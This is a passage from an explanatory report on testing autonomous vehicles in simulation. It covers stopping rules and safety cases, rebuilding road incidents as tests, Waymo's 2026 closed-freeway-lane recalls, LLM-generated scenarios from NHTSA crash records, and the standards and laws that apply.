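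In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), Liu and colleagues try to make coverage more rigorous by adding tests until these cover enough of the possibilities to reach a target confidence, such as 95%. They assume that a car that passes one test will also pass similar ones, and they place tests closer together where the situation is more dangerous. They set the probability of a hidden failure close to a passed test to zero, so the confidence depends on an assumption that the tests don't check. A nearby test could easily have missed one failure they found, in which Autoware sometimes got stuck in a roundabout, but only when another vehicle was in a very specific position relative to it.

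Equal coverage can also put the tests in the wrong places. Suppose testers divide 1,000 tests equally among 20 types of scenario, and 1% of the scenarios in one type cause a failure. The table shows the chance of missing the failure altogether, depending on how common that type is in normal driving:

| Share of driving | 50 tests of each type | 1,000 random scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 90% |
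| 40% | 61% | 2% |

Equal coverage is better than random testing at finding failures in rare situations, but worse in common ones. Zhao and colleagues show that this holds more generally, so neither method is always better for making a system safer.

One rule is to stop testing when the estimated remaining risk is low enough. This rule is the closest to what people want to know, and Zhao and colleagues argue that stopping should depend on it. It is also the most demanding, because the estimate needs a realistic distribution of scenarios, which changes as towns build new roads, and because errors in the simulator carry over into the estimate. The estimate also misses anything that the distribution leaves out. If the simulated traffic has no emergency vehicles, a million safe miles provide no evidence of how the car reacts to an ambulance.

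Agrawal and colleagues call for stopping rules that account for risk, but leave the details as an open problem. A practical approach would be to use a different rule for each stage. The loop could run until two different search methods have stopped finding new kinds of failure and every important condition has some tests. Developers would then freeze the software version, and testers would run a final assessment of a size set in advance. The budget should cover both stages, so that testers can still measure the failure rate after the search.

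### Putting the results into a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to Liu and colleagues, the standard UL 4600 provides methods for assessing such cases for autonomous vehicles. Different test results support different parts of the argument:

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A search found a confirmed failure | The system does not always meet the requirement |
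| A search found no failure | The system passed those runs, but its failure rate is unknown |
| The system passed the regression suite | Those earlier failures have not returned |
| Random or weighted runs gave a low failure rate | The rate is probably low for that version, simulator and distribution of scenarios |

*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) describes how to turn such results into a decision. A failure that breaks a fixed requirement rules out the system immediately, however low the average failure rate. If there are no such failures, the assessor estimates how likely and how severe the remaining hazards are and compares this risk with the level considered tolerable.

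In the truck study, the 2,000 random runs support the claim that the planner collides in fewer than 0.15% of cut-ins. This claim applies only to one simulated scenario, one version of the planner, and the position errors that Warner and colleagues assumed. They chose those errors to represent the worst performance that a sensor specification would allow, and argue that any sensor meeting the specification should be at least as safe.

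That argument is reasonable for the size of the errors, but it may not hold for their pattern over time. The simulated errors average zero, and the method treats each moment separately. A slightly misaligned real sensor might place the other vehicle half a metre too far left for the whole manoeuvre. Each error would be small, but the planner could not average them out. The safety case should therefore include evidence of both the size of the real sensor's errors and their pattern over time.

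The diffusion model's search found nine collisions, and in five of them the truck could still have braked in time. A safety case should describe these five planner failures and what the developers did about them, because the 0.15% limit on the failure rate doesn't reveal them. If the developers changed the planner, the 2,000 random runs no longer count directly as evidence for the new version, and the testers need to run a new set.

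## Bringing in evidence from deployed systems

Cars in service come across situations that nobody thought to simulate, such as an odd layout of cones at roadworks. Operators can therefore add a second, slower feedback loop that starts on the road. When a car does something wrong, engineers find the event in its logs, rebuild it in simulation and vary it. They then add the variations to the test set and use them to check the fix.

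### From an incident to a test

Someone first has to notice the incident. Cars record far more driving than people can watch, so programs search the logs for signs of trouble, such as hard braking or a collision. A car that drives smoothly into a lane closed by cones produces neither. To find this, engineers would need a different search, such as comparing the car's route with planned closures.

Next, engineers have to work out what was at the scene. The software's list of detected objects won't include a sign that it missed, but engineers can look for the sign in the camera images, if the car kept them. Other causes leave no record. A lorry may have knocked over a cone ten minutes before the car arrived, or the driver in the next lane may have been looking at a phone. A reconstruction needs a value for every detail, so engineers have to guess the ones they can't recover. They should mark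 these guesses so that colleagues don't later treat them as evidence.

Other road users are harder to rebuild, because they might have behaved differently if the car had. Suppose a car was travelling at 25 m/s with another car 30 metres behind it at the same speed. The new software brakes at 4 m/s² at a point where the old software kept going. If the simulator replays the recorded path of the car behind, the two collide after:

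√(2 × 30 ÷ 4) = 3.9 seconds

This is the kind of false collision that fixed paths can cause, and an engineer who took it seriously might reject a good fix.

Alternatively, the engineer can replace the recording with a driver model that reacts, but then has to choose its reaction time, which can decide the result. If the car behind brakes equally hard, it avoids a collision only if it starts braking within 30 ÷ 25 = 1.2 seconds. A model that always reacts in half a second would miss the rear-end collisions that slower drivers cause. It is safer to try a range of reaction times and report how the result changes.

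Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *REARL*, found another problem for longer reconstructions: simulated traffic can start out close to real traffic and then drift away from it. Their program checks the speeds and spacing of the simulated vehicles during the run and compares them with the most similar of 15 typical scenes from motorway recordings. If the difference is too large, an LLM adjusts how the vehicles drive.

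This helped, but the distributions of simulated and real speeds still differed by about 0.31 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average time gap between vehicles was about 23 seconds, which Bi and colleagues describe as conservative. Traffic that spread out would rarely challenge the car under test. Drift matters less for an incident that lasts only a few seconds.

Before using a reconstruction to check a fix, engineers should run the old software in it. If the old software doesn't fail, the reconstruction probably leaves out whatever caused the original failure, and a pass with the new software is weak evidence that the fix works. If the old software does fail, they can keep the reconstruction as a regression scenario and vary the conditions around it. For a closed lane, they might change the spacing of the cones, the lighting and the car's speed.

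### How Waymo uses its logs

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, described its version of this loop in December 2025. A program called the Critic searches the driving logs for poor driving. Engineers then create examples of better driving in those situations and use them to train the driving software. They test the new version in a simulator, where the Critic checks whether the problem is gone. Waymo releases the update only after a separate safety review.

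The Critic both finds the problems and judges the fixes, so a kind of poor driving that it can't detect could go unnoticed at both stages. The alternatives become training data, so the software may overfit to those events unless developers also test it on held-out variations. Waymo's description is too general to show how far it already does this testing.

Since February 2026, Waymo has also used a *generative world model*, an AI model that generates what a car's sensors would record as it moves through a scene. Waymo based it on Genie 3, a Google model that generates interactive environments. Engineers can change how the car drives, rearrange the road and traffic, or use text to set conditions such as the weather. They can also turn a dashcam or phone video into a simulation.

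When engineers replay a recorded incident, the new software may steer left where the old software went straight, and the recorded camera images then show the scene from the wrong place. A world model can generate the view from the new path. It can also generate situations that the cars have rarely or never recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and snow on the Golden Gate Bridge.

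But the world model partly invents the new view. If a car missed a closure because one sign was dirty and half hidden, the model might generate a clean, visible sign in its place, and the car would pass the test. A scene can look convincing to a person and still affect the driving software differently from real sensor data. One way to check is to generate a scene that a car has driven through and compare the software's decisions on the generated and real sensor data. Close agreement would support using the model for similar scenes, but not necessarily for very different ones, such as an elephant on the road.

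### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. Waymo described the events up to July in a recall filing to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). News reports cover the later events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures |
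| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and, in June, decided to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | – | Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents | – |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents | California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November |
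| 19 November | – | Waymo filed another recall for closed lanes, without a finished fix |

The June recall was a software update. According to NHTSA, Waymo attributed the problem to the software failing to recognise construction zones, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The update improved recognition, gave construction zones more priority and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures and enabled remote staff to help more when a car entered one.

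The problem persisted into the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, takes the counts for October and November from the new recall documents. The three incidents on 9 November are probably the ones that KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places on US Route 101 near Burlingame, although Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives the date as 5 November. In both accounts, a Waymo car tried the next day to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on another freeway.

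The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED reports that the DMV pointed to the earlier restrictions and corrective measures after the May incidents, and will keep the ban until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The order covered only California, but Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo had been offering them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter adds that Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

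Waymo's November recall covered 4,488 vehicles, and the immediate remedy was to keep them off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events in the recall. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it is still working on a permanent remedy.

### What the record shows about the fixes

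The recall filing for the spring incidents describes no tests. Its first version, which NHTSA dates to 17 June, only outlines the remedy, and the July version lists the changes without explaining how Waymo checked them. The public therefore can't tell whether Waymo had simulated such closures before April, or which scenarios it used before returning to freeways in June.

It is also unclear whether the autumn incidents had the same cause as the spring ones. If they did, the June update was incomplete. If the cause was new, the update may have worked as intended but solved a narrower problem than "construction zones" suggests. In the spring incidents, vehicles entered closures in two ways, by passing a sign at a ramp and by driving between cones from the next lane. A regression suite for one would not necessarily cover the other.

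The number of incidents alone doesn't show how much the June update helped. The spring filing lists 13 incidents and the November documents list 11, but neither figure accounts for how many lane closures the cars met. If the update cut the chance of entering a closed lane by 80% and the cars then met five times as many closures, the number of incidents would stay the same. The update would have been a large improvement, but too many cars would still be driving among road workers.

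Showing that a fix works takes a lot of driving. Suppose a car enters a closed lane once in every 2,000 closures it meets. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 6,000 independent closures without an incident after the fix to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. A simulator can provide those closures much faster than freeway driving can, but the result depends on simulated cones and signs causing the same software errors as real ones.

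NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had turned off its red lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo had updated the software by the time the report was filed. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether that update had failed to stop the cars from passing school buses. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. As with the closures, a change in the number of violations is hard to interpret without knowing how many school buses the cars met.

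The second recall in November shows why a reconstruction needs the right timing. It came after a collision in which a Waymo car had followed a police officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer. A test that keeps the officer in full view would miss that situation, so engineers would have to vary when the officer disappears and for how long. According to Claims Journal, Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

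### Building scenarios from crash records

Engineers can also learn from failures of other companies' cars. NHTSA publishes reports of crashes involving automated vehicles. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) tried to turn these reports into simulator scenarios automatically. Each report has fixed categories, such as road type and how each vehicle was moving, and usually a written description of the crash.

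Most of the reports dropped out before any simulation:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| All crash records | 2,295 |
| Records with a readable description | 1,911 |
| Both vehicles going straight, turning left or turning right | 235 |
| Scenarios, one for each group of similar records | 20 |

About 10% of the records reached the grouping stage. The largest cut came from limiting the vehicles to three movements that are easy to reproduce in the simulator, MetaDrive. This excluded reversing cars, for example, even though reversing crashes are good test cases. Of the 235 remaining crashes, 214 happened at intersections and only 9 involved roadworks.

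For each group, one LLM agent rewrote the description so that the simulator could reproduce it. A second agent turned the rewritten description into a scenario with starting positions, speeds and types of movement. If the first run didn't end in a collision, a third agent adjusted the scenario to bring the vehicles closer together. All three agents used GPT-5.2, a 2025 model.

The first agent sometimes had to invent a crash because the records contained nothing useful about what had happened. For one group, it wrote a plausible story about a driver who ran a red light. It could also replace a crash that the researchers considered irrelevant to their system. The scenarios are better understood as new tests inspired by crash records than as reconstructions. They may still expose faults, but a failure in one doesn't explain the original crash.

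Parashar and Fan report that 17 of the 20 scenarios matched the categories they started from. In two of the other three, the second vehicle moved in the wrong direction, and in the third the LLM added roadworks that should not have been there. The count of 17 may be slightly too high, because in another group the category has the second vehicle turning left but the generated description has it going straight on.

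Four scenarios ended in a collision on the first run. All four had roadworks in the simulation, including the one where the roadworks were a mistake. This fits the researchers' observation that the driving policy often hit cones. The third agent then adjusted the other 16 scenarios once each and reduced the smallest gap between the vehicles in 14 of them. The gap stayed the same in one scenario and grew from 3.6 to 8.0 metres in another, set on a roundabout. The paper describes the roundabout scenario as an example of a side collision, which is hard to reconcile with the reported gap.

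The policy under test was a simple formula for following other traffic, not the software of any car in the crash records. Its collisions with cones are therefore evidence only about that formula, and perhaps unsurprising. The study also didn't compare its 20 scenarios with 20 drawn at random from the same simulator settings, so it doesn't show that the crash records helped to find the collisions. It does show how testers can use a small set of records to identify a condition that a standard test leaves out. Only 9 of the 235 crashes involved roadworks, but because the records were grouped by type, three of the 20 scenarios did.

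Crash records would have revealed little about Waymo's closed-lane problem, because Waymo reported no collisions from the closed-lane events in the November recall. An engineer at another company could learn from the June recall filing that cars drove between cones while avoiding other hazards, but would still have to guess how far apart the cones were, how fast the cars were going and what the surrounding traffic was doing.

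### What standards and laws require

Two international standards from 2022 are relevant to this loop. Both are voluntary unless a contract or regulation makes them binding. ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, requires manufacturers to plan their field monitoring before release, then assess and act on newly discovered hazards, such as a closure layout that a car misinterprets. ISO 34502 covers how to derive test scenarios and evaluate the results. It helps engineers place a scenario from the field among their other tests, but the duty to look for one comes mainly from ISO 21448.

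UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021 in the countries that apply it, covers cars that can drive themselves in their lane on motorways. Manufacturers must monitor safety-relevant incidents, deal with the weaknesses they reveal and have a way to update the vehicles. They must also report critical incidents to the authority that approved the system. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving, which also includes monitoring and reporting in service. The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 places similar duties on manufacturers of fully automated vehicles.

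In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government itself to monitor how authorised vehicles perform. It also provides for inspectors to investigate what caused incidents, without assigning blame. Much of the Act depends on detailed regulations, which the government planned to complete in 2027.

The US does not require equivalent federal approval before a self-driving system goes on the road. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Manufacturers must also recall vehicles with a safety defect. States can add their own rules. California updated its rules on 28 April 2026, and a background paper from the California State Assembly (2026) calls this the most significant change since the state first allowed driverless cars in 2018. The update gives the DMV new enforcement tools and covers its role in collecting data on how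 the vehicles operate.

A company can report an incident and fix the fault without producing a good test. It could disable freeway driving, as Waymo did in November, and address the immediate safety concern without creating a new scenario. It needs the test when it wants to resume freeway driving. Potter reports that before lifting the ban, the DMV wants evidence from Waymo that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

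Drone operators have reporting duties too, but the threshold can be high. Under the main US rules for small drones, the pilot has to report an accident within ten days if it causes a serious injury, a loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to someone else's property. EU rules require operators to report a broader range of safety-related occurrences. If the canyon drone lost the missing person behind foliage and flew home undamaged, the US accident rule would not require a report, so the operator would have to find the failure in its own logs.
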